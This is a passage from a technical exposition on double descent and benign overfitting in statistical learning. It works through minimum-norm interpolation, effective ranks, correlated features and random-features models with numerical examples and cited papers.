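For large n, the eigenvalues spread over the interval from (√γ − 1)² to (√γ + 1)², following a distribution called the Marchenko–Pastur law. The lower end is zero at the threshold γ = 1, where the variance diverges, and then rises again to 0.0024 at γ = 1.1 and 0.17 at γ = 2. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021) finds that the smallest positive eigenvalue also controls the excess error when the model is trained by gradient descent.

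An example with two farms shows the effect. Suppose both had rainfall one standard deviation above the mean. The first had an average temperature, and the second was 0.1 standard deviations warmer. Their noise terms were +0.5 and −0.5. If rainfall and temperature are the only features, p = n and the exact fit is unique. Fitting the noise adds 0.5 to the rainfall coefficient and −10 to the temperature coefficient, because a temperature difference of 0.1 has to account for a noise difference of 1. These errors add 0.5² + 10² = 100.25 to the excess error.

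If the model also uses nitrogen, which was average at the first farm and one standard deviation above average at the second, the farms now differ clearly in one feature. The minimum-norm fit can put most of the noise difference there. It still reproduces all the noise, but with much smaller extra coefficients of 0.5, −0.10 and −0.99, which add only 1.24 to the excess error. Hastie and colleagues explain the second fall in the same way, since more columns in X generally allow an exact solution with a smaller norm.

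With uncorrelated features, the eigenvalues reach zero only at γ = 1, so the test error has a single peak. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) concerns designs with several peaks.

### Early history of the peak

The name "double descent" dates from the 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal, but physicists and pattern-recognition researchers had described the peak long before, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) document in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1989 Vallet and colleagues found it in classifiers trained on artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression. In 1990 Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result, that in certain settings the error falls as n/p moves away from 1. In 1998 Skurichina and Duin improved a classifier at p = n by adding random features, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data that resemble those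 from 2019.

According to Loog and colleagues, the 2019 paper's contribution was evidence of the same shape in methods other than minimum-norm linear regression. The older work had also found methods without a peak. The error of a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, changed steadily in the same experiments.

Vallet and colleagues varied the number of examples and kept the number of features fixed. In that setup, the peak means that more data can make predictions worse. With 200 features, an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1, the finite-sample formulas give an expected excess error of 3.5 for 100 examples, 10.0 for 180 and 1.0 for 400. Going from 100 to 180 examples nearly triples the error because it brings n close to p.

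### What a falling curve leaves out

On this curve, the model learns less as it grows beyond γ = 1, because the bias rises throughout that range. The test error still falls after the peak, but only because the variance drops faster than the bias rises.

The variance drops because the whole coefficient vector shrinks. Hastie and colleagues show that above the threshold its squared length tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). At SNR 5 and σ² = 1, that is 14.5 at γ = 1.1 and 0.6 at γ = 10, compared with 5 for the true coefficient vector. As γ grows further, the fit approaches the null predictor and its excess error approaches r². At SNR 1 the excess error keeps falling as γ grows past the peak, but it always stays above the null predictor's. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against reading double descent as a claim that larger models always generalise better.

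The curve also keeps r² fixed as γ changes, so it does not show how test error changes when useful features are added to a model one at a time. Belkin and colleagues analyse that case, in which D features matter in total and the model uses only p of them. Because the features are independent, the effects of the omitted ones behave like additional label noise. The formulas above still apply if r² counts only the included features and the squared coefficients of the omitted ones are added to σ². Each added feature then lowers the effective noise, so bigger models can have lower test error.

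Their illustration has D = 100 features, n = 40 examples, a total squared signal of 1 and σ² = 0.04. If we add features in random order, their formula gives a test error, including σ², that starts at 1.04 with no features, rises to 1.72 with 20 and 25 with 42, and falls to 0.67 with all 100. The full model has the lowest test error on this curve, even though it fits the noise exactly. With random selection, the full model is best whenever the SNR is above D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here.

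The result depends on not knowing which features matter. Belkin and colleagues also consider a model that takes the features in order of importance, with squared coefficients that shrink as 1/j². In that model, the test error falls to 0.12 at 14 features, peaks around 40, falls again to 0.44 at 53 and rises to the same 0.67 at 100. This is a complete double descent, but the second minimum is more than three times as high as the first. Overparameterisation helps in this example when there are many weak features and no way to choose between them.

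Mitra separates the two effects by varying the number of relevant features independently of the number of examples. The peak stays at p = n. When noise is low, the model starts to predict well at about the point where it includes all the relevant features, which can come before or after the peak. The peak shows where an exact fit becomes possible, but it is little evidence of whether the model contains the right features.

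These curves are for uncorrelated features and no penalty. With correlated features, the error can keep falling beyond the threshold. Ridge regression with the best λ has a lower error at every γ and no peak.

### Other exact fits to the same data

When p > n, every other exact fit has the form β̂ + v, where Xv = 0. Adding v leaves the training error at zero but changes predictions on new inputs, which vary in all p directions.

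The change in test error follows from expanding a square. The error of β̂ within the space perpendicular to the training inputs is −Πβ, where Πβ is the missed signal. Adding v turns this into v − Πβ, and the test error changes by

‖v‖² − 2v·Πβ.

If the direction of v is unrelated to the signal, v is as likely to point towards the missed signal as away from it. The second part therefore averages to zero, and the test error rises on average by the squared length of v. In the original farm example, changing the nitrogen coefficient from 0 to +10 raises the test error from 1.75 to 81.75 (σ² included), and changing it to −10 raises it to 121.75. The average of the two is 101.75, which is 10² above the original.

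Gradient descent never removes such a component from its starting vector, because the component does not affect predictions on the training data. Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, calculate that for Gaussian features and a random starting vector of squared length R², this component adds (1 − 1/γ)R² to the excess error. With γ = 2, SNR 5 and σ² = 1, starting from a random vector as long as β instead of from zero raises the excess error from 3.5 to 6, which is worse than the null predictor's 5. The training error is the same in both cases.

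They saw a related pattern in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights when they fit the training data exactly, and the test cross-entropy grew roughly as the cube of the weight norm. The linear formula does not predict that exponent, and cross-entropy also rises when a network assigns higher probability to its wrong answers, even if it makes no more of them.

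An exact fit can also be better than the minimum-norm one if v points towards the missed signal, as it does when the nitrogen coefficient has its true value of 1. The training data do not determine this choice, but prior knowledge can help. Mitra compares the minimum-norm interpolator with the exact fit that has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which favours solutions with many zeros. If the labels are free of noise and few enough of the true coefficients are non-zero, this second fit has zero test error over a range of model sizes where the minimum-norm interpolator does not. The advantage comes from correctly assuming that β has many zeros. With extreme overparameterisation, both fits become as poor as the null predictor.

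No choice of v can remove the carried noise. For any exact fit b, subtracting Xβ from both sides of Xb = y gives X(b − β) = ε, so the part of b − β in the span of the training inputs is always Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) uses this argument to show that every exact linear fit has at least the variance of the minimum-norm interpolator. The excess error of any exact fit is therefore at least σ²/(γ − 1) in the limit. When γ is below 1 + 1/SNR, no exact fit can beat the null predictor, even one chosen with full knowledge of β. This threshold is 1.2 at SNR 5 and 2 at SNR 1.

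### Rare datasets with very large errors

The limiting curve describes typical large datasets. Zhu and Lu ask how often the training inputs happen to produce a far larger error. They average over the label noise and the true coefficients, so that the training inputs are the only remaining source of chance. For fixed n and p, they prove that the probability of the variance exceeding a large value x shrinks in proportion to

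x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2).

The error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors become rarer only as a power of their size, even when the features are Gaussian. A very large error occurs when one training input lies almost exactly in the span of the others. Its distance D from that span is then tiny, so one eigenvalue of XXᵀ is close to zero and the single term 1/D² is very large.

The exponent depends on how far the model is from the threshold. At p = n it is 1/2, so an error 100 times as large is only 10 times as rare. At p = n + 2 it is 3/2, so the error has a finite mean but infinite variance across datasets, and an average over a few simulated datasets would be a poor estimate of that mean. With 100 examples and 200 features, the exponent is 50.5, and errors far above the curve practically never happen.

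Zhu and Lu checked the exponents on simulated datasets of six examples with 6, 7, 9 or 11 features, using 200,000 datasets for each number of features. For Gaussian features, the estimated exponents were 0.50, 1.01, 2.11 and 3.29, against predictions of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The last estimate is the least accurate because extreme errors are rare with 11 features and hard to sample. In the most extreme datasets, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly all of the variance. Uniform and Laplace features gave similar results.

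They also compare exact fits with ridge regression as n grows and γ stays fixed. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the probability that the excess error exceeds its limit by a given amount falls roughly as

exp(−½·|γ − 1|·n log n).

For ridge regression with a fixed λ > 0, this probability falls at least as fast as exp(−cn²) for some positive constant c. The penalty keeps the fit from dividing by a number close to zero, so one unlucky training input can no longer raise the test error much. Zhu and Lu conclude that interpolation can be fragile even when it is accurate on average. At n = 100 and γ = 2, the expression above is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the risk is negligible even though corrections to the expression are large at that sample size. The risk matters in practice for models close to the threshold and for very small samples, where it affects every exact linear fit because all of them carry the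 same noise.

The limit that Hastie and colleagues prove does not cover heavy-tailed features, which often take extreme values, because it requires the features to have a finite moment of order above four. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) analyses such features in models fitted with a penalty. The random influences on the coefficients differ from one coefficient to the next, whereas with Gaussian features they average out to a common size. A single model fitted to heavy-tailed features can therefore estimate some coefficients accurately and others very badly.

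## Linear regression with correlated features: where the noise goes

When features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, adding more of them beyond the interpolation threshold dilutes the label noise, but the fit also loses most of the signal. With correlated features, an exact fit can dilute the noise and keep the signal. For example, rainfall readings from a hundred neighbouring weather stations mostly rise and fall together, so their average varies a lot from farm to farm, while the differences between stations vary little.

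The eigenvectors of the features' covariance matrix C generalise this. They are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the eigenvalue s_i is the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction, in decreasing order. Measuring coefficients along these directions leaves the length of every coefficient vector unchanged, so the minimum-norm interpolator stays the same. The excess error (σ² not included) becomes

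Σ s_i(β̂_i − β_i)².

An error of a given size in the coefficients adds little to the test error if it lies along a weak direction, meaning one with a small s_i. An exact fit also fits the label noise, which does the least harm when it is spread over many weak directions.

### Weak directions as a ridge penalty

Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples, and the inputs have ten strong directions of variance 1, which carry all the signal, and 100,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, whose true coefficients are zero. Let S and W be the strong and weak columns of the training input matrix X, so that XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ.

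Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is a sum of 100,000 squares with mean 0.001, so it is close to 100. The off-diagonal entries average zero and have a typical size of 0.3. The whole matrix is therefore roughly 100 times the identity, with eigenvalues between about 81 and 121, and the fitted strong coefficients are approximately

Sᵀ(SSᵀ + 100·I)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the ten strong features alone, with nλ = 100. On those features, the model behaves like a ridge regression, which does not fit the labels exactly. The coefficients on the weak features fit the residuals, so the full model has zero training error.

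Since SᵀS is close to 1,000 times the identity, each strong coefficient shrinks by a factor of 1,000/1,100, losing one eleventh of its value. This shrinkage adds r²/121, or about 0.008r², to the excess error. Noise in the ten strong coefficients adds another 0.008σ². The noise in each weak coefficient has variance 0.0001σ², and multiplying this by the feature variance of 0.001 and the 100,000 directions gives 0.01σ².

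With σ² = 1 and an SNR of 5, the excess error is about 0.06. The same number of uncorrelated, unit-variance features would give 4.96, barely below the null predictor's 5.

### The two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for general eigenvalues. They use two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

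r_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} s_i)² / Σ_{i>k} s_i².

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both effective ranks equal the number of those directions. If one of them has nearly all the remaining variance, both ranks are close to 1. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

Bartlett and colleagues set the boundary between strong and weak directions at the smallest k for which the rank r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1. They prove that the eigenvalues of the weak part of XXᵀ are then equal up to a constant factor, so the weak directions together act as a ridge penalty. This penalty also prevents the near-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ that cause the peak at p = n.

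R_k measures how far the noise spreads. Write T for the total variance of the weak directions. Fitting the noise gives weak coefficient i a variance of about σ²n·s_i/T², which adds s_i times that amount to the excess error. The sum over all weak directions is σ²n/R_k. The k strong coefficients add roughly the σ²k/n of ordinary least squares, so the variance is of order

σ²(k/n + n/R_k).

Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order on the expected excess error. If k is larger than some fixed fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant times σ². The noise therefore adds little error only if k is much smaller than n and R_k is much larger than n. Their constants depend on the shape of the feature distribution but not on n, p or the eigenvalues. In the example, k = 10 and both ranks are 100,000, so the expression gives 0.02σ², close to the 0.018σ² found above.

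The theorem assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent components with light tails. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for the linear approximation to very wide neural networks, even though its eigenvalues may decay slowly enough.

### What happens to the signal

Their upper bound on the bias is much looser. It is a constant times r²·s₁·√(r₀/n) when r₀ is below n, which gives 0.33r² in the example even before the constant. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, improved it to

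Σ_{i>k} s_iβ_i² + (T/n)²·Σ_{i≤k} β_i²/s_i.

In the example, this gives 0.01r², close to the calculated 0.008r². If the components are independent and the true coefficients have random signs, the average bias has a lower bound of the same order.

The first sum is all the signal in the weak directions, which are also the directions that absorb the noise. The fit loses almost all of this signal. In the example, it would recover about 1% of any true weak coefficient. The second sum is the shrinkage of the strong coefficients, which is smaller for directions with higher variance and larger when the weak directions have more total variance.

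### A formula for any covariance

Bounds of the right order can still be off by a factor of two or more. Hastie and colleagues give a formula without unknown constants, which one can rearrange as follows. First find the positive number κ that solves

Σ s_i/(s_i + κ) = n.

Here κ is the ridge penalty that the weak directions amount to, and s_i/(s_i + κ) is the share of coefficient i that survives the fit. For an exact fit these shares must add up to n. This is a fixed-point equation, because κ depends on the shares and the shares depend on κ, but a computer solves it quickly. Writing D for the sum of the squared shares, the two parts of the excess error are approximately

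variance = σ²·D/(n − D)

bias = n/(n − D)·Σ s_iβ_i²·(κ/(s_i + κ))².

If every s_i is 1, then κ = γ − 1 and the formulas give the curve for uncorrelated features. Hastie and colleagues prove that the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/7) if the eigenvalues stay between fixed positive limits and γ stays away from 1. They expect the true rate to be n^(−1/2).

The table shows the formula's results for the worked example and three variations. All four have zero training error, n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and r² = 5, with the signal in ten directions of variance 1.

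| Other directions | Total variance T | Variance | Bias | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 of variance 0.001 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 of variance 0.001 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 of variance 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| 100,000 of variance 1 | 100,000 | 0.010 | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Cutting the number of weak directions to 2,000 barely affects the signal, because the implied penalty is tiny. But R_k is now only 2n, so the noise does not spread across enough directions, and the test error is 2σ² instead of 1.02σ² plus a little bias. If we instead keep all 100,000 weak directions and raise their variance to 0.1, the noise does as little harm as it did at the original variance, but the implied penalty is a hundred times larger and the fit loses 83% of the signal. A good fit needs many more weak directions than examples, and their total variance must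 be well below n times the variance of a strong direction.

Fitting the noise does not help here. Ordinary least squares on only the ten strong directions has an excess error of 0.01, a sixth of the interpolator's, but it requires knowing which directions to keep.

### The price of interpolation

Would another exact fit have coped better with 2,000 weak directions? Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) calculated the lowest excess error that any exact fit can have in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. Their ideal interpolator knows both the true coefficients and the noise in each training label. It starts from β and adds whichever vector fits the noise at the least cost in test error. Let Z be the training inputs rescaled to have unit variance in every direction. The excess error of the ideal interpolator is then

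εᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹ε,

and for Gaussian features this averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), whatever the covariance. Zhu and Lu's argument for uncorrelated features gives the same limit.

With 2,010 features, the floor is 0.99σ² and the minimum-norm interpolator's variance is 1.00σ², so choosing a different exact fit could barely have reduced the variance. With 100,010 features, the floor drops to 0.01σ².

The extra test error from interpolating noisy data is therefore of order σ²n/p, which vanishes only if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Muthukumar and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for other light-tailed features, and one weaker by a factor of ln n for bounded features such as sines and cosines.

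### Lost signal and false features

Muthukumar and colleagues describe two ways in which the minimum-norm interpolator can fall short of this ideal, and illustrate both with waves sampled at n evenly spaced points. A wave of frequency k has the same values at those points as waves of frequency k + n, k + 2n and so on, known in signal processing as its aliases, so a learner cannot use the training data to tell them apart.

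Suppose the true function is a constant equal to 1, and each frequency has 99 aliases. The minimum-norm fit divides the coefficient equally among the constant and its 99 aliases, so the constant keeps only 1% of its value. Muthukumar and colleagues call this loss "signal bleed". The same division also reduces the effect of noise, cutting the variance to σ²n/p.

The other 99% of the signal goes to the aliases, which agree with the true function at the training points but add false waves everywhere else. Muthukumar and colleagues call this contamination. Fitted noise contaminates predictions in the same way.

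When the features have unequal variances, the fit divides the coefficient among the waves in proportion to their variances. If the true wave has variance 1 and each of 100 aliases has variance 0.001, the true wave keeps 1/1.1 of its coefficient, the same 91% as in the worked example. The aliases add only 0.00008 to the excess error, because the lost 9% splits into 100 small uncorrelated pieces.

Unequal variances amount to a prior belief that the signal lies in the high-variance directions, and someone has to build that belief into the features before seeing any labels. If the signal lies in the low-variance directions instead, it has little effect on the model's predictions, just like the noise absorbed there.

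Exact fits that use few features avoid spreading the signal too widely, but they handle noise badly. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients uses at most n of the p features. When the labels are pure noise, its excess error is at least of order σ²/ln(p/n), which falls far more slowly than σ²n/p as features are added.

Two papers cover norms between these extremes. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) establishes benign overfitting for fits that minimise the ℓ_p norm, for any fixed p above 1. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) gives conditions that are together sufficient for benign overfitting with such norms. One condition is that nσ² is small compared with an effective rank that equals R_k for the Euclidean norm.

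### The latent-space model

The most natural case in which strong directions carry the signal is one where many features measure the same few underlying quantities. In the latent-space model of Hastie and colleagues, each example has d hidden variables z, and both the label and the features depend on them linearly:

y = θᵀz + ξ,  x_j = w_jᵀz + u_j.

The terms ξ and u_j are independent noise. Each vector w_j has length 1 and each u_j has variance 1, so half of each feature's variance is signal and half is noise. Because the vectors w_j cover the hidden space evenly, the features have d strong directions with variance 1 + p/d and p − d weak directions with variance 1. The coefficient vector lies entirely in the strong directions.

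For p > n, the test error falls steadily as p grows and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. If d = 20, n = 400, θ has squared length 1 and ξ has variance 0.1, the formula above gives a test error of about 0.70 with 500 features, 0.26 with 800, 0.12 with 4,000 and 0.11 with 40,000. These values include the 0.1 of label noise.

With uncorrelated features of equal variance, the bias grew with p. Here, each new feature is another noisy measurement of the same 20 quantities, and the measurement errors average out. The variance along the strong directions grows at the same rate as the number of weak directions, so the shrinkage stays near d/n, or 5%, while the noise spreads over more weak directions.

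Hastie and colleagues also found that the best ridge penalty at large p is zero, even with noisy labels, because the feature noise already adds roughly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ, as a ridge penalty would. They trace this effect to Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995). Tsigler and Bartlett show that the best penalty can be negative when the signal-to-noise ratio is high, because the weak directions then shrink the signal too much.

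The signal must align with the strong directions. If the true coefficients are spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, Hastie and colleagues find the same general behaviour as with uncorrelated features, and the best ridge penalty is always positive.

### The best achievable exact fit

The ideal interpolator uses the true coefficients, so nobody can compute it in practice. Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, looked for the best exact fit that does without them. They allow knowledge of the covariance C, the SNR and the covariance of a prior distribution for β, and they consider only fits that are linear in the labels. The one with the lowest expected test error is

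β̃ + C⁻¹Xᵀ(XC⁻¹Xᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xβ̃),

where β̃ is the best linear estimate of β under the prior, a form of ridge regression. The formula first estimates the signal without trying to fit the labels exactly. It then fits the leftover part of the labels in the way that adds least to the test error.

Expanding the square shows that the excess error of this two-step fit is at most that of β̃ plus the error added by interpolating. In the worked example, a prior that puts nearly all the signal in the ten strong directions would give an excess error of about 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the minimum-norm interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues had proposed a similar fit for sparse signals, with a sparse estimate in place of β̃. If only k features matter, the excess error of their fit is of order σ²(k·ln(p/k)/n + n/p), which they show is the best possible order for an exact fit.

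Oravkin and Rebeschini prove that the minimum-norm interpolator can be arbitrarily worse than their optimum. The formula of Hastie and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose n = 1,000, with 1,000 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.000001. The minimum-norm interpolator fits nearly all the noise with the 1,000 strong directions, as if p were equal to n, and its variance is about 50σ². Interpolating the noise need add only 0.01σ² to the test error, because an exact fit can use the other 100,000 directions.

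Gradient descent can reach the optimal fit if it starts at β̃ and multiplies each update by C⁻¹, which makes it converge as fast along the weak directions as along the strong ones. If it starts at any fixed vector instead, it gives the lowest variance of any exact fit, but not necessarily the lowest test error. In simulations with no preferred direction for β, Oravkin and Rebeschini estimated C and the SNR from the training data alone and got nearly the same test error as with the true values.

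### How narrow the conditions are

Benign overfitting requires a slowly decaying tail of eigenvalues, to spread the noise, and a total variance that is small compared with n, to preserve the signal. If the distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions, these demands nearly contradict each other. Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues of the form

s_k = k^(−α)·(ln(k + 1))^(−q)

and prove that overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and q is above 1.

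A pure power law with α above 1 fails because r_k is then about k/(α − 1). This means r_k reaches a fixed multiple of n only when k is proportional to n, so k/n does not go to zero. This is why kernels with power-law eigenvalues typically give tempered overfitting. If α = 1 and q ≤ 1, the total variance is infinite.

Even within the permitted range, the noise's contribution to test error shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. With α = 1 and q = 2, both k/n and n/R_k are of order 1/ln n, so halving this contribution requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand examples to a million.

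The conditions are easier to meet when the number of features grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues take features with exponentially decaying eigenvalues and add a little independent noise to all p of them. Overfitting is then benign if p grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n. With too little added noise, more of the decaying eigenvalues are large relative to the noise, and the number of strong directions becomes comparable to n.

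A dataset from a fixed distribution with finitely many features can meet the conditions at one sample size and not at another. With the 100,010 features of the worked example, an SNR of 5 and σ² = 1, the excess error is 1.37 for 100 examples. It falls to 0.06 for 1,000 examples, where overfitting is almost harmless, then nearly doubles to 0.11 for 10,000. The error is higher at 100 examples because the weak directions shrink the signal by half, and at 10,000 because there are only ten weak directions per example to absorb the noise.

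## Two-layer models with a fixed random first layer

In linear regression on the raw inputs, a model has one coefficient per input, so its size cannot change without changing the information it uses. The random-features model separates the two. An input x with d coordinates passes through N units, and the prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs,

a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x).

The activation φ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. Each w_j is a random vector of length 1, drawn before training and never changed. Training adjusts only the output weights a_j, so this neural network is also a linear regression on N random features.

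Let Z be the n × N matrix of unit outputs on the training inputs. As in linear regression, an exact fit to arbitrary labels requires Z to have rank n. With the ReLU and most other nonlinear activations, Z generally first reaches rank n at N = n, whatever d is. This depends on the nonlinearity, because if φ returned its argument, every prediction would be linear in x, and no number of units could fit arbitrary labels once n exceeded d.

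### The formula for the test error

Mei and Montanari (2019) derived the exact test error in *The generalization error of random features regression*, in the limit where d, n and N grow with N/d and n/d fixed. Their inputs lie on a sphere, and each coordinate has unit variance. We first consider a linear target, y = β·x + ε, with ‖β‖² = r² and noise variance σ².

The activation enters through a split into three parts. Because w_j·x is close to a standard Gaussian variable g, one can write

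φ(g) = μ₀ + μ₁g + μ⋆h(g),

where μ₀ is the mean of φ(g), μ₁ is the mean of g·φ(g), and h(g) is a nonlinear remainder with mean zero and unit variance, uncorrelated with g. For the ReLU, μ₀ = 0.399, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ⋆ = 0.301. The constant part drops out of the limiting error. The other two parts matter only through the ratio ζ² = μ₁²/μ⋆², which is 2.75 for the ReLU.

The nonlinear remainders act almost like independent noise in the features. Two random vectors w_j and w_k have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the linear parts of two units have a correlation of that size. The correlation between their remainders is only about 1/d, which is too small to matter when N is of the same order as d. The features therefore resemble those of the latent-space model, where many noisy measurements share a few underlying quantities, except that here the number of underlying quantities, d, grows with n.

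Mei and Montanari state their result for any ridge penalty, as a ratio of long polynomials. For the minimum-norm interpolator with N > n, one can rearrange it into a much shorter form. First find the positive κ that solves

ζ²/(ζ² + κ) + 1/κ = n/d.

This is the fixed-point equation for correlated features again, divided by d. The first term, which we can call q, is the share of each linear coefficient that survives the fit, and 1/κ is the part of the fit that the nonlinear remainders absorb. With D = dq², the excess error (σ² not included) is

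[n(1 − q)²r² + Dσ²]/(n − D) + n/(N − n)·[(1 − q)r² + σ²].

The first term is the excess error with infinitely many units. It is the formula for correlated features, with d strong linear directions and infinitely many weak nonlinear ones that together act as a ridge penalty. The second term is the extra error from having only N units. It diverges at N = n and shrinks towards zero as N grows.

For d = 100 inputs, n = 200 examples and N = 400 ReLU units, κ = 0.814, q = 0.772 and D is about 60. The infinite-width term is 0.074r² + 0.424σ². Since n/(N − n) = 1, the second term is 0.228r² + σ². The excess error is therefore 0.303r² + 1.424σ², most of it due to the limited number of units.

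The table uses the same 100 inputs and 200 examples, sets r² = 1 and varies the number of units. The values are excess errors computed from the limiting formulas, so they are approximate at this size.

| Model | No label noise | SNR 5 | SNR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
| 100 units | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 180 units | 2.56 | 4.36 | 11.56 |
| 200 units | infinite | infinite | infinite |
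| 220 units | 2.36 | 4.44 | 12.78 |
| 400 units | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 units | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Infinitely many units | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Least squares on the raw inputs | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Null predictor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The peak resembles the one for linear regression with uncorrelated features, but here the error is lowest at infinite width, where it is well below that of any model with fewer than 200 units. With noisy labels, the infinitely wide interpolator beats least squares on the raw inputs, although least squares has the correct form for this target. This is because the nonlinear remainders act as a ridge penalty, which plain least squares lacks. But when the SNR is below about 0.46 in this example, even the infinitely wide interpolator does worse than the null predictor.

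### Error without label noise

In the first column of the table, the labels are an exact linear function of 100 inputs, so least squares on the raw inputs can recover the function perfectly from 200 examples. But a random-features model fitted to the same data has a positive error at every width, and the error diverges at 200 units.

Below the threshold, the reason is that N random units cannot represent the linear target exactly. If q is recalculated with N in place of n, the best possible output weights leave an error of (1 − q)r², however much training data there is. The test error, including σ², works out as

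[σ² + (1 − q)r²]/(1 − N/n).

This is the least-squares formula σ²/(1 − γ). The unrepresented part of the target acts as extra label noise, as omitted features do in linear regression. With 100 units, that part is 0.45r², and fitting the weights on only 200 examples doubles it to the 0.90 in the table.

Above the threshold the fit is exact, but it relies on the nonlinear remainders to match the labels. Those remainders take new values at a new input and add false variation to the prediction. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues, 2020) calls this "deterministic noise", as opposed to the random noise in the labels. Adding units spreads both kinds of noise over more features and averages them out. The error that remains at infinite width, 0.07 in the example, comes mainly from shrinkage, because the fit keeps only 77% of each linear coefficient.

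A nonlinear part of the target causes further error. A general quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, far too many to estimate when the number of examples is proportional to d. Mei and Montanari treat the nonlinear part as a random function with variance F², and find that the model learns none of it. Their formula adds F² to σ² as extra training noise, then adds it again to the excess error because the prediction misses the nonlinear part of every new label. In the example with 400 units and no label noise, setting F² = 0.2 raises the excess error from 0.30 to 0.79.

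### Noise, sampling and initialisation

A random-features fit depends on random draws of the training inputs, the label noise and the first-layer weights. The draw of the weights corresponds to the random initialisation of a neural network. Mei and Montanari average over the label noise only and call the remaining error bias. This bias peaks at N = n, which is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of bias as error from a model's mistaken assumptions, since a larger model should be less restricted.

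Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, average over all three sources and prove that the remaining bias never increases with width. They split the variance into a share for each source alone and a share for each combination of sources. The share for a pair is the variance that the two sources explain together, minus what each explains by itself.

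The table applies their formulas to the example with 400 units, r² = 1 and σ² = 1. The averaged models share the same training data and differ only in their first-layer weights.

| Part of the excess error | One model | Average of 10 | Average of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Initialisation | 0.073 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Sampling of inputs | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
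| Initialisation with sampling | 0.156 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Sampling with label noise | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| All three together | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Total | 1.727 | 0.621 | 0.498 |

Label noise has no share of the variance on its own or jointly with initialisation alone, because its effect on a prediction depends on which inputs have the noisy labels. Averaging K models divides every share that involves initialisation by K. Here a single model is worse than the null predictor and the average of ten is clearly better, although all ten models and their average fit the noise exactly.

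Only the share for initialisation with sampling and the share for all three sources diverge at N = n. The first is present even without label noise, so noiseless data also produce a peak. Averaging over infinitely many initialisations or infinitely many independent training sets would remove both shares. Averaging over training sets leaves an error of only 0.125 in the example, but it requires new data for every model.

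This split also settles a disagreement about what causes the peak. d'Ascoli and colleagues divided the variance in a fixed order and attributed the peak to label noise and initialisation, not to sampling. Adlam and Pennington show that a different order would assign the same variance to sampling. The diverging terms are interactions between sources of variance, so both attributions are arithmetically correct, but a reader could easily mistake either for a claim about a single cause.

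The infinite average has the same error, 0.498, as a single infinitely wide model. With 800 units in total, a single model has an error of 0.91, while the average of two 400-unit models has an error of 1.11. Above the threshold, the formula always gives the single larger model a lower error. Below it, averaging can be better, because doubling a model from 100 to 200 units takes it to the peak, while averaging two 100-unit models avoids the peak. d'Ascoli and colleagues add that averaging needs much less computation, because the computation needed to fit a ridge regression grows faster than its number of units. In their calculations for n = d and an SNR of 100, the infinite average with almost no penalty also had a lower error than a single model with the best penalty at every width they plotted.

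They tested how far these results apply to trained networks, using five-layer networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 reduced to ten input dimensions. Scaling up a network's output kept its weights close to their initial values. In this regime, known as lazy training, the network behaves like a linear model on random features. Near this regime, the error of an average over 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. When the weights could move further, the averaged error dipped around the threshold and then rose with width. The random-features formula does not describe this behaviour because it assumes that the first layer is not trained.

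### Why Gaussian features often give the same answer

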